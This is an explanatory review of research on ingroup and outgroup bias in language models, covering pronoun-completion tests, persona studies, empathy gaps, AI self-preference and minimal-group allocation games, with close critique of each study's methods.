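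The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on versions of the posts with some sentences removed. They used word lists to find sentences about "we" or "they" and a sentiment dictionary to find the positive and negative ones. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, half of the negative "they" sentences, or half of both made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more. Removing both kinds entirely lowered the two biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and solidarity almost disappeared.

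This is good evidence that the gap depends on the text a model learns from. It also suggests that a developer would have to filter very thoroughly to remove the gap, since a model trained on half the offending sentences was nearly as biased as one trained on all of them. However, the experiment used one very small model and a narrow kind of text, and nobody has shown that the same filtering would work on a large model's full training data.

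### The same test in Mandarin

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ten Chinese models, five base and five instruction-tuned, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and ERNIE. The feminine form of "they" (她们) sounds the same as the default form (他们), which covers men, mixed groups and groups of unstated gender. The researchers compared "we" with each form, and the two forms with each other. They also used seven openings besides "We are", such as "We believe" and "Our way is".

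The researchers also measured sentiment and toxicity, which are easy to confuse. They used a vote of three classifiers to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the result matched their own labels for 83.5 per cent of a sample of 200 sentences. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, which scored each sentence between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to drive someone out of a discussion. A negative sentence isn't necessarily toxic, since it may only criticise a policy. Positive sentences can also do harm, for example by repeating a flattering stereotype.

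Nearly all the models wrote more positively after "we" and more negatively after "they", but often only slightly. Many of the odds ratios lay between 1.0 and 1.2, and an odds ratio of 1.2 would raise a 40 per cent rate of positive sentences to 44 per cent. Hostility was markedly stronger in the base models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias in these models comes more from negativity towards outgroups than from warmth towards ingroups. However, their regressions, like the English ones, lack the neutral subject needed to separate the two.

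Toxicity scores were higher after "they" than after "we" in nearly every model, by about 0.01 to 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Instruction tuning often shrank the sentiment gap but had less effect on the toxicity gap. Completions after the feminine "they" had higher toxicity scores than those after the default form, mainly in base models. In most instruction-tuned models, sentiment was about equally negative for both forms.

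Such scores are hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the base model Yi-1.5-6B wrote of women, "They are often labeled as 'bad women.'" The sentence repeats an insult, but it could come from a text that objects to the insult, and an automatic score for that sentence alone does not show whether it does.

Liu and colleagues then named 240 actual groups in prompts of the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". The sentiment results come from one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Both biases were strongest for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, with odds ratios typically above 1.4. For ethnic groups within China and for levels of education, the odds ratios were close to 1 or the biases were reversed. Toxicity was also usually higher after "they", but for sexual orientation it was higher after "we". A general tendency to favour "us" would not by itself produce these differences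 between groups, so what the model has learned about each group must matter too.

### Conversations with real users

Researchers choose the prompts in these experiments, and few people ask a chatbot to finish the sentence "They are". In their third study, Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations for sentences starting with "We are" or "They are". WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. The search produced 25,395 sentences, about four-fifths of them written by models.

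The published paper pools the two collections. The preprint by Hu and colleagues, which covered 56 models, gives the odds ratios for each.

| Who wrote the sentences | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Users in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Models in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.55 | 3.08 |
| Models, pooled (published version) | 1.80 | 1.57 |
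| Users, pooled (published version) | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The gap therefore also appears when nobody is testing for it. In both collections, users were clearly more hostile than the models. Some of a model's negativity may come from the user's request, since the model is replying to it.

Neither collection is a good sample of how people use chatbots now. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations recorded between April and August 2023 on a free website that required no registration. Almost half were with one model, Vicuna-13B. Some groups of requests followed a single template so closely that a script had probably submitted them. Common topics included business questions and help with writing, and a model that drafts a letter for a company will write "We are pleased". In such a sentence, "we" refers to the user's group, and the model is doing what the user asked.

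Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in WildChat's Chinese conversations, where the users' odds ratios were close to 1 and the models' were about twice as high. The models seem to have added a bias that the users did not have, whereas in the English data the users were at least as biased as the models. But the Chinese sample includes only 493 sentences by users, against 3,586 by models, so the estimate for users is imprecise. The models were also versions of ChatGPT, mostly GPT-3.5, rather than any of the ten Chinese models in the main experiment. Together, the two analyses do not establish whether chatbots amplify their users' bias.

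### Newer models and training to remove the gap

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3. They replaced the sentiment classifier with GPT-4.1, which rated from 0 to 100 how much each "We are" sentence favoured the ingroup and how much each "They are" sentence disparaged the outgroup. Its ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points.

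| Model | "We are" sentences: favouring the ingroup | "They are" sentences: derogating the outgroup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

These scores show that newer models still write warmly after "We are". The scores are harder to interpret than odds ratios because the two columns measure different qualities and the scale has no point that marks the absence of bias. The paper reports outgroup hostility in every model except DeepSeek-3.1, yet DeepSeek-3.1 scored higher on it than GPT-4.1. A separate analysis compares the pronouns directly by averaging the happiness ratings of the words in each set of sentences, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 0.47 lower for the "They are" sentences.

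The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people use at the end of 2026. Results from tuned models suggest that the gap in current systems is smaller than in base models but still present. Even this is uncertain, because the comparisons often changed the prompt along with the training.

Prama and colleagues also tried to remove the gap through training, using a procedure they call ingroup-outgroup neutralization. They collected 3,000 sentences that models had written either without a persona or with a conservative or liberal one. Both personas raised the bias scores. They kept only the sentences that GPT-4.1 rated as strongly biased. GPT-4.1 then wrote a moral judgement of each sentence, and then a neutral version of that judgement that considered several perspectives.

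The training had two parts. In the first, a model learned to produce the neutral judgement when given a biased sentence. In the second, it learned to prefer the neutral judgement when given both, through direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The table gives the scores without a persona.

| Model | Ingroup score before | After | Outgroup score before | After |
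|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 64.1 | 22.6 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 64.5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked far less well. Three examples lowered Llama-2's ingroup score only to 49.9. The difference in word happiness between "We are" and "They are" sentences also shrank, from 0.47 to 0.05. This second measure matters because it does not depend on GPT-4.1, which both wrote the training judgements and rated the results. The trained models may have scored well partly by picking up a style that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral.

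What the models learned is less clear. The training showed them how to comment on biased sentences in a balanced way, not how to write better ones. Afterwards, the liberal persona's vocabulary included "write" and "sentences", which suggests that some of the output had begun to discuss the task itself. The tests also used the same kind of sentence as the training, so they do not show whether a trained model would treat an outgroup better when dividing money or judging an answer. In October 2026, Prama and colleagues reused the procedure in a study of which connections inside a model produce the gap.

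### Do the pronouns measure group bias?

All of these studies infer group bias from a difference in tone between completions of "We are" and "They are". But a model with no tendency to favour a group would still write warmer sentences after "We are" if it had learned only that "We are" often opens a company's website and "They are" often opens a complaint.

One sentence printed by Hu and colleagues reads like a customer service letter: "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused to you." The classifier labelled it negative, so familiar uses of "we" can also narrow the measured gap. Prama and colleagues still found words such as "family-owned", "services" and "announce" more often after "We are" once neutralization training had removed most of the emotional language.

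"They" can also refer to things other than people. In the same study, the words most closely associated with "they" in text written without a persona included "shiny", "multicolored" and "bobbing". These words sound like descriptions of objects and are not hostile.

In the Chinese data, the filter for short and repetitive text removed a larger share of "we" sentences than of default "they" sentences for all ten models. For GLM-4-9B, it kept 58 per cent of the "we" sentences and 72 per cent of the "they" sentences. This is consistent with "we" leading into stock phrases more often, though Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected sentences were repetitive and how many were just short.

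However, company websites cannot be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues obtained similar results when they controlled for the topic of the sentence and when they used openings such as "We believe" and "Our way is", which are less typical of advertising. Controlling for topic only partly controls for the type of document. The "As X, we are" prompts in the Chinese study are a stronger test because both versions describe the same group. For many kinds of group, the model wrote more negatively when it described the group as "they".

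There is also evidence that people have positive or negative associations with the pronouns themselves, outside any particular document. Perdue, Dovidio and colleagues (1990), in *Us and Them*, showed 23 students pairs of letter strings and asked which was a real word. One nonsense syllable, such as "xeh", always appeared with "us", "we" or "ours", and another always appeared with "them", "they" or "theirs". Although none of the students had noticed the pattern, they later rated the first syllable 0.68 standard deviations above their average for pleasantness and the second 0.35 below it.

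Another experiment, with 32 students, included a neutral condition, which the tests on language models lack. A computer flashed "we", "they" or "xxx" for 75 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to report it. The students then decided whether a word such as "kind" or "cruel" could describe a person. They recognised positive words in 747 milliseconds after "we", compared with 810 after "they" and 804 after "xxx". For negative words, the times after "they" and "xxx" were again almost the same. In the syllable experiment, too, the syllable paired with "they" was not rated significantly lower than syllables paired with other pronouns, so for these students "we" was a positive word and "they" was close to neutral.

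The samples were small, and some later priming studies have replicated poorly, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight. If the pattern is right, it is a reason to doubt the label "outgroup hostility" for the models' results. A model that associates "we" with positive words and is neutral about "they" would still write a larger share of negative sentences after "They are" than after "We are", and this difference would appear as hostility in the regression.

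These experiments do not support inferring group identity from pronouns either. Perdue and colleagues suggest that "we" became positive because people keep meeting it alongside pleasant things. They add that their experiments cannot show whether the positive association is with the word itself or with the groups it stands for, and that some of it may come from people's good opinion of themselves, since "we" includes "me". A language model could learn an association between words from text alone, without belonging to any group.

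In the fine-tuning experiment, models trained on posts by Twitter partisans, who use "they" for the other party, wrote about "them" with much more contempt. The posts widened the gap so much that polite company websites are probably not its only cause. But the models had also read thousands of examples of people using "they" this way. The experiment shows that models learn hostility from writers who are hostile to a group, but not that a model has placed itself in one of the groups. The hostile text can do the same harm in either case.

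A prompt in which "they" refers to the model's own group could separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of group membership. For example, a model could be told that it belongs to Group Blue, then asked to complete a sentence beginning "They are" that a member of Group Gold says about Blue. If the tone comes from the pronoun, or from imitating a hostile speaker, the sentence should be negative. If the model favours its own group, the sentence should be more positive than one written by a model with no assigned group.

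## Assigning the model an identity

Researchers can name the model's group with a persona, such as "You are a Republican", whereas the opening "We are" leaves the group unstated. They can then check whether the model's answers move towards that group and away from its rival.

### Answering questionnaires in character

In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave personas to the chatbots ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Gemini and Llama 2. The models rated their agreement with 17 survey statements on a scale of 1 to 9. Eight statements expressed individualism, such as "One should live one's life independently of others", and nine expressed collectivism, which puts the group's wellbeing first. The researchers presented each statement 100 times without a persona and 100 times with one. The persona was an individualist in English, French and German, and a collectivist in Chinese, Japanese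 and Korean.

Dong and colleagues defined ingroup bias as the rise in agreement with the persona's own values, and outgroup bias as the fall in agreement with the opposing values. In English, the individualist persona raised ChatGPT's agreement with individualism from 7.00 to 8.49 and lowered its agreement with collectivism from 7.37 to 3.41. Across the six languages, the average fall was 3.96 points and the average rise was 1.15, a ratio of about 3.4. The ratio was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.8 for Llama 2. They concluded that negativity towards the outgroup exceeded positivity towards the ingroup.

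The limits of the scale could account for much of this difference. ChatGPT already agreed with both sets of values, so in English its individualism score could rise by at most 2.00 points, while its collectivism score could fall by up to 6.37. The persona produced 75 per cent of the possible rise and 62 per cent of the possible fall. As a share of the possible change, the ingroup shift was larger than the outgroup shift in English, German, Chinese and Japanese, and slightly smaller in French and Korean.

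The test also probably doesn't involve an outgroup. The English prompt describes "a person attributing extremely more importance to Individualism", which names a value rather than a group of people, so a model that rates collectivism lower is following the prompt.

Later that year, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used groups that do have rivals. GPT-4o rated six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

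| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

The Republican persona raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. These shifts were about equally strong, at 54 and 55 per cent of the largest possible changes. For the Democratic persona, the figures were 72 and 69 per cent.

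The prompts also included political beliefs. The Republican persona's prompt, for example, included the belief that the government should provide fewer services. When the researchers used only the party label or only the belief, the pattern was the same but much weaker. The label therefore has some effect of its own but does not account for the whole result.

Dong and colleagues proposed the Republican persona to offset GPT-4o's default lean. It reduced the gap between the two sets of statements from 3.96 points to 1.44, whereas an instruction not to discriminate by political stance reduced it only to 3.00. But the remaining gap favours the Republican side, so the persona overcorrected, and a user who wants an impartial answer would get a simulated Republican's. The persona's answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for each set, so an average near zero does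 not mean the individual answers were moderate.

A similar test with gender is more informative, because the prompt "Suppose you are a man" doesn't mention any beliefs. GPT-4o rated five hostile statements about men and five about women. As a man, it rejected the statements about men more firmly than before it was given an identity (from −1.06 to −1.80) and those about women less firmly (from −2.58 to −2.08). As a woman, it rejected the statements about men less firmly (−0.54), but it also rejected those about women slightly less firmly (−2.43), which is the opposite of ingroup favouritism. Every average stayed below zero, so neither persona agreed with the hostile statements overall.

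### Predicting another person's feelings

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tests whether models reproduce people's tendency to empathise less with outgroup members. A prompt such as "You are a white person" assigns the model the role of perceiver. The model is then given a description of something that happened to another person, the experiencer, such as feeling sad after several job rejections, and predicts the intensity of the emotion from 0 to 100.

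The 6,050 events come from a collection of real people's accounts, and the researchers changed only the identities of the perceiver and the experiencer. What the experiencer felt does not depend on who reads about it, so if the model's prediction changes with the perceiver, at least one prediction must be wrong.

The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups under 18 names (such as "a Black person" and "an African American"), 21 nationalities and five religions. Hou and colleagues tested every pairing within each category, with seven versions of the prompt. They averaged the predictions for each pair over all events and standardised the averages:

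z = (pair's average − mean of all pairs) / standard deviation of all pairs

The empathy gap is the mean z for pairs from the same group minus the mean z for pairs from different groups. A positive gap means the model predicted stronger emotions for ingroup members. The table gives the gaps for the default prompt.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
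| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

All but the last two religion gaps are larger than chance would readily produce. Across the seven prompts, 77 of the 84 gaps were positive.

The calculation divides each model's scores by that model's own spread, so these numbers do not show how many points the predictions differed by. A model that gave nearly the same prediction for every pair could still have a large standardised gap. Hou and colleagues report the spread for Llama-3.1-8B, so its gaps can be converted back to points. They are about 27 points out of 100 for race or ethnicity, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion, which are very large differences for identical events.

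The wording of the prompt strongly affected these differences. When the researchers rewrote the accounts in the third person, the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 13, 17 and 22 points. The original accounts were written in the first person, and the model may sometimes have confused the narrator with its own persona. Prompts that instructed the model to follow the persona strictly widened the gaps, and one raised the nationality gap from 29 points to about 74.

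Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, was the main exception. Its average gap over all categories and prompts was 0.13, compared with 2.11 for the 8B version, and its religion gap was negative with five of the seven prompts. This may mean that more capable models are less prone to the bias, but one large model from 2024 is not enough to show that.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B also reflect particular conflicts. Among nationality pairs, the model gave its lowest prediction for a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer, and a similarly low one for a Ukrainian perceiver and a Russian experiencer.

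### Writing as a conservative or a liberal

Prama and colleagues combined personas with the pronoun test in their 2025 study. They told five models to consider themselves conservative or liberal in US politics and to write distinct, creative sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 to 100, as it did for sentences written without a persona. The table gives the outgroup hostility scores of four of the models.

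| Model | No persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both personas raised hostility in all four models, and the conservative persona raised it more. In each model, adding the liberal persona made a bigger difference than switching from liberal to conservative. Naming the opposing party in the prompt raised hostility by only another 8 or 9 per cent on average, which suggests that the models were already mostly treating "they" as political opponents.

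Prama and colleagues also report that liberal personas showed stronger ingroup solidarity, but this finding is much less secure than the one about hostility. The difference was clear in Llama-3.1, where the liberal persona scored 92.2 and the conservative one 76.3, but DeepSeek-3.1 and Grok-3 scored about the same with either persona. For Gemma-2, the liberal persona scored higher in this test (85.5 to 81.4) but lower in the paper's baseline scores for its bias-reduction training (88.3 to 92.7). In OLMoE, a small open model that they tested separately, the conservative persona scored 41.5 and the liberal one 20.0.

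Even the hostility finding depends partly on the judge, GPT-4.1, whose average error of 12.6 points is larger than the difference between the two personas in most of the models. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a tendency to read conservative vocabulary as hostile would not. The conservative text also scored 0.25 points more negative on the word-happiness ratings, but in those ratings a word such as "crisis" counts as negative whether or not the sentence blames anyone for it.

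### Role-play or bias?

When a model assigned a conservative persona expresses hostility to liberals, it may be accurately imitating conservatives rather than showing a tendency to favour whichever group it is in, just as an actor can play a bigot convincingly without being one.

One way to test the role-play explanation is to ask real members of the group the same questions. None of the studies above did this, but *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used a Pew Research Center survey in which US partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. People rated their own party about 1.6 points more favourably than its opponents rated it. Base models given a short demographic persona understated this gap, and Llama-3.1-70B produced a gap of only about 0.3 points.

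GPT-4o agents with detailed life stories came much closer, with gaps of 1.3 points in ratings of Democrats and 1.5 in ratings of Republicans. But their answers varied much less than those of real partisans. Dividing each gap by its standardised effect size gives the spread of the answers, which for ratings of Democrats was about 0.35 points among the agents and 0.74 among people.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built each persona from one person's answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, then asked the model to rate, as that persona, its warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points larger for the personas than for the people themselves. It fell to the human level when the researchers removed statements such as "You hate Donald Trump", which they had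 generated from the respondents' most extreme ratings.

Removing those statements barely changed the agents' judgements of character. With the full persona, every Democratic and Republican agent called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. These judgements softened only when the researchers also removed the party label. The survey had no matching questions, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, but real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous.

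Michailidis and colleagues suggest salience as an explanation. A survey records a person's party even if they rarely think about it, whereas a model with a persona reads its party before every decision. This could keep the membership active in situations where it would not guide a person.

Other studies also find that models caricature the partisans they simulate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents imitating real social media users wrote hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often as the users did. *CoMPosT* (2023) found more exaggeration in simulated Republicans than in simulated Democrats on average. The extra hostility of Prama and colleagues' conservative personas could therefore come partly from a cruder stereotype of conservatives.

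These comparisons are good evidence that personas are often inaccurate. They do not rule out role-play, since a bad actor is still acting.

Another test is to assign groups with no known rivalry, so that the model has no feud to imitate. The study by Hou and colleagues partly does this. Its 21 nationalities make 420 pairs of a perceiver and a foreign experiencer, and most pairs, such as a Brazilian reading about a Filipino, involve no famous conflict. A few hostile pairs could not produce the whole nationality gap in Llama-3.1-8B. But the model may also have learned that people in general care less about foreigners, and may be imitating that tendency.

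Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, assigned models both real and invented identities. They had models match the names of two AI systems with good and bad words. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94 per cent of its choices, but when told that it was Gemini, it did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Most of the other comparisons also reversed, although Gemini showed no clear preference when told that it was ChatGPT. Models told that they were "Kingo", a fictional system, preferred Kingo and its fictional maker, Ramp AI.

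Kingo is a fictional company, so no model could have learned a rivalry involving it. This makes the result the best evidence here that an assigned identity can create a preference by itself. The result mainly concerns a model's preference for itself, though Kingo comes close to being an ingroup.

Lehr and colleagues argue that neither priming nor role-play explains the effect. Their case against priming is strong. If merely reading the name were enough to cause the effect, telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" should also have made them favour ChatGPT, but it often made them favour the other system.

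The case against role-play is weaker. Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model playing a role would switch to this new one, and the preference barely changed. But similar instructions also had little effect on GPT-4o's political lean in experiments by Dong and colleagues, where the model had no persona to play. Such instructions may be too weak to show whether a model is playing a role. Lehr and colleagues also found that models with no assigned identity matched "me" with good words, but this could be an association between words, like the one people have between "we" and good words.

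Tasks with a correct answer can also test whether a model portrays an identity accurately, because an accurate portrayal should not make it fail at something the person could do. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), ChatGPT scored 33 per cent lower on average on reasoning questions when assigned the persona of a physically disabled person than when assigned that of an able-bodied one. A physical disability does not prevent someone from answering such questions, so the lower score reflected a stereotype. It was not ingroup favouritism, since no other group was involved.

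*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) comes closer to testing favouritism by having personas detect hate speech. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more likely than the other to flag attacks on their own side. In Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas were more likely to flag attacks on either side. But real partisans might moderate in the same way, and without their decisions on the same posts, the results could reflect either favouritism by the model or accurate imitation of partisans. *Truth or Tribe* and *From Single to Societal* (2025) also test whether agents side with similar personas in disagreements about facts.

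Finally, researchers can remove the persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of how political loyalties shape people's reasoning, using ten models without personas, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. This suggests that much of the partisanship in persona studies comes from the persona. That explanation fits well with role-play, but also with the idea that a model must be in a group before it can favour it. Similarly, the larger gaps that Hou and colleagues found with strict personas could reflect more committed role-play or stronger identification.

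### When the reader cannot see the persona

Whether a hostile sentence comes from role-play or bias makes little difference to someone who doesn't know the model had a persona. Developers usually put personas in a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user does not see. A reader who sees "They are destroying our country" in a social media post has no reason to think it is role-play. Dong and colleagues point out that people often cannot tell AI text from human text, and tend to take first-person pronouns and contractions as signs of a human author. A model speaking as a member of a group will often use the first person.

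The same applies when a model makes a decision or helps people communicate. If a moderation system with a partisan persona overlooks an attack on someone, that person goes unprotected, even if the persona is accurate. Hou and colleagues worry about tools that help people write to each other. An assistant that takes on its user's nationality, for example, could underestimate a foreign colleague's distress and suggest a colder reply than the user would have written.

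Some everyday systems already have an assigned identity. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on the ChatGPT website but not through the developer interface, where it had no hidden prompt stating its identity. They then had models rate a job applicant who praised one AI system and dismissed another. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to the applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. The differences are small, but they could decide between two otherwise equal applicants.

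The distinction still matters to the developer because it determines how to fix the bias. If the bias comes from the persona, rewriting the prompt may be enough, as it was for the exaggerated party feelings in the study by Michailidis and colleagues. If the bias remains without the persona, the developer has to change the model.

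## Dividing points between arbitrary groups

A model assigned to "Group Blue" has no character to imitate, because the group has no history or reputation. If the model favours other Blues, role-play explains this less well than it explains a conservative persona's hostility to liberals. Dividing points between such groups is also the closest replication of Tajfel's experiment that researchers have run on language models.

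### Single decisions

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, gave GPT-4 five games in which it chose between two options, each with one payoff for a partner and one for itself. The partner belonged to the model's own group in some runs and to another group in others. A control condition mentioned no groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the generous option, which gave the partner more.

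| Other option (partner, model) | Generous option (partner, model) | No groups | Ingroup partner | Outgroup partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 87% | 80% | 0% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 7% | 47% | 7% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 87% | 93% | 53% |

In the first game, GPT-4 could give its partner another 350 points without reducing its own. It usually did so for an ingroup partner and never for an outgroup partner. Averaged over the five games, it chose the generous option 84 per cent of the time for an ingroup partner, 56 per cent when the prompt mentioned no groups, and 24 per cent for an outgroup partner. Mentioning groups therefore made it more generous to ingroup partners and less generous to outgroup partners. In the human experiments pooled by Balliet and colleagues, only the increase for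 ingroup partners was clear.

Leng and Yuan summarised the choices with a formula from behavioural economics. When the model has more points than its partner, an option is worth

value = ρ × partner's points + (1 − ρ) × model's points

and when the model has fewer, σ replaces ρ. The higher the weight, the more the partner's points count in favour of an option. A negative weight means they count against it. The estimates of ρ were 0.601 for an ingroup partner and 0.327 for an outgroup partner, and the estimates of σ were −0.051 and −0.218.

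In the third game, the model can keep 600 points and end up ahead of its partner, or accept 500 and end up behind. With an ingroup partner, the formula gives keeping 600 a value of about 420 and accepting 500 a value of about 490, so the generous option scores higher. With an outgroup partner, the values are about 502 and 456, so keeping 600 scores higher. GPT-4 chose the higher-scoring option every time.

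For people in a similar experiment by Yan Chen and Sherry Li (2009), ρ was 0.474 for ingroup partners and 0.323 for outgroup partners. Leng and Yuan concluded that GPT-4 was more biased towards its ingroup than people are, and suggested that its training text is more positive about "same groups" than "different groups". The percentages in the table are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Fifteen or so runs are enough to establish the difference between 100 and 0 per cent, but not the exact size of the smaller differences.

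Lee's *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026) copies the minimal group experiment more directly. According to Chen, it sorts agents into arbitrary groups before a single allocation in which they lose nothing, and the agents favour their ingroup. Its subtitle describes the result as "human-like minimal-group bias".

Language models' training data includes descriptions of Tajfel's experiments, which complicates any such replication. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether naming an experiment in the prompt changes how models respond. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented an ordinary task, but followed it in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

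In the minimal group task, Bose defined groups using both painting preferences and nonsense labels assigned by a coin toss. The main finding was that gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points at all. A one-sentence persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable, sharply reduced the refusals. An average that excludes refusals may overstate how readily the model favors one group.

### Free and costly giving

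A single allocation cannot show whether a model favours its group because of the label or because of what the group has done. Chen separated the two by giving agents a shared history. Eight agents in two groups play ten rounds, and in each round every agent divides ten points between one peer from each group. The logs of the agents involved record each split and everyone's group. By the end, each log has about thirty entries.

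Each agent then makes a series of decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Each decision is a separate call to the model, with no memory of the others. The versions Chen compares differ in only one respect. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated six of the tests on three Claude models, for a total of about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls.

Favouritism is the ingroup candidate's points minus the outgroup candidate's, so it ranges from −10 to +10. As in the worked example, the label effect is the change in favouritism when an agent with no history is shown the labels, and the history effect is the further change when the agent is also given its log.

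Chen measured both effects in two versions of the task. In the first, the agent must give away all ten points, and the prompt includes the line "you receive nothing either way." In the second, the agent can also keep points for itself, so it keeps one fewer for each point it gives away.

GPT-4.1-mini responded mainly to the label when giving was free and mainly to history when giving was costly. In the free version, the label effect was 6.23 points and the history effect was 0.42, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.86 to 1.69. In the costly version, the label effect fell to 1.84 and the history effect rose to 3.77, about twice the label effect. A researcher who ran only one version would not find that the relative size of the two effects depends on whether giving is costly.

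| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
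| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. Among those twelve, the median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving was costly. The history effect when giving was costly was positive for thirteen of the fifteen models, and for eleven it was between about 3.5 and 8 points.

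Chen attributes the small history effects in the free version to a ceiling. The ceiling is clear for GPT-5.6 Terra, where the label alone produced a gap of about 9.57 points out of a possible 10 and history added the remaining 0.43. The explanation is less complete for GPT-4.1-mini, where history could have added almost 4 points but added very little. Some of that model's individual answers may have been at the ceiling even though its average was not.

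The gap is smaller in the costly version partly because an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide. The gap would shrink even if the agent divided the rest in the same proportion. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini splits its points evenly when it cannot see the labels. A gap of 6.23 in the free version then means the ingroup candidate gets 81 per cent of the points. If the model keeps about four points in the costly version, as agents did in one of Chen's follow-up tests, a gap of 1.84 means the ingroup candidate gets about 3.9 points and the other gets 2.1, an ingroup share of 65 per cent. The label therefore matters less in the costly version, but the fall from 6.23 to 1.84 exaggerates the change.

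The same arithmetic can inflate the history effect. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With one, they kept at most 2.8 on every model except GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-6 Astra. Chen describes this as a norm of generosity that the history also carries. An agent that gave its ingroup 2 points without a history and 10 with one, and gave the outgroup nothing either time, would have a history effect of 8, even though its bias as a share of what it gave would be the same.

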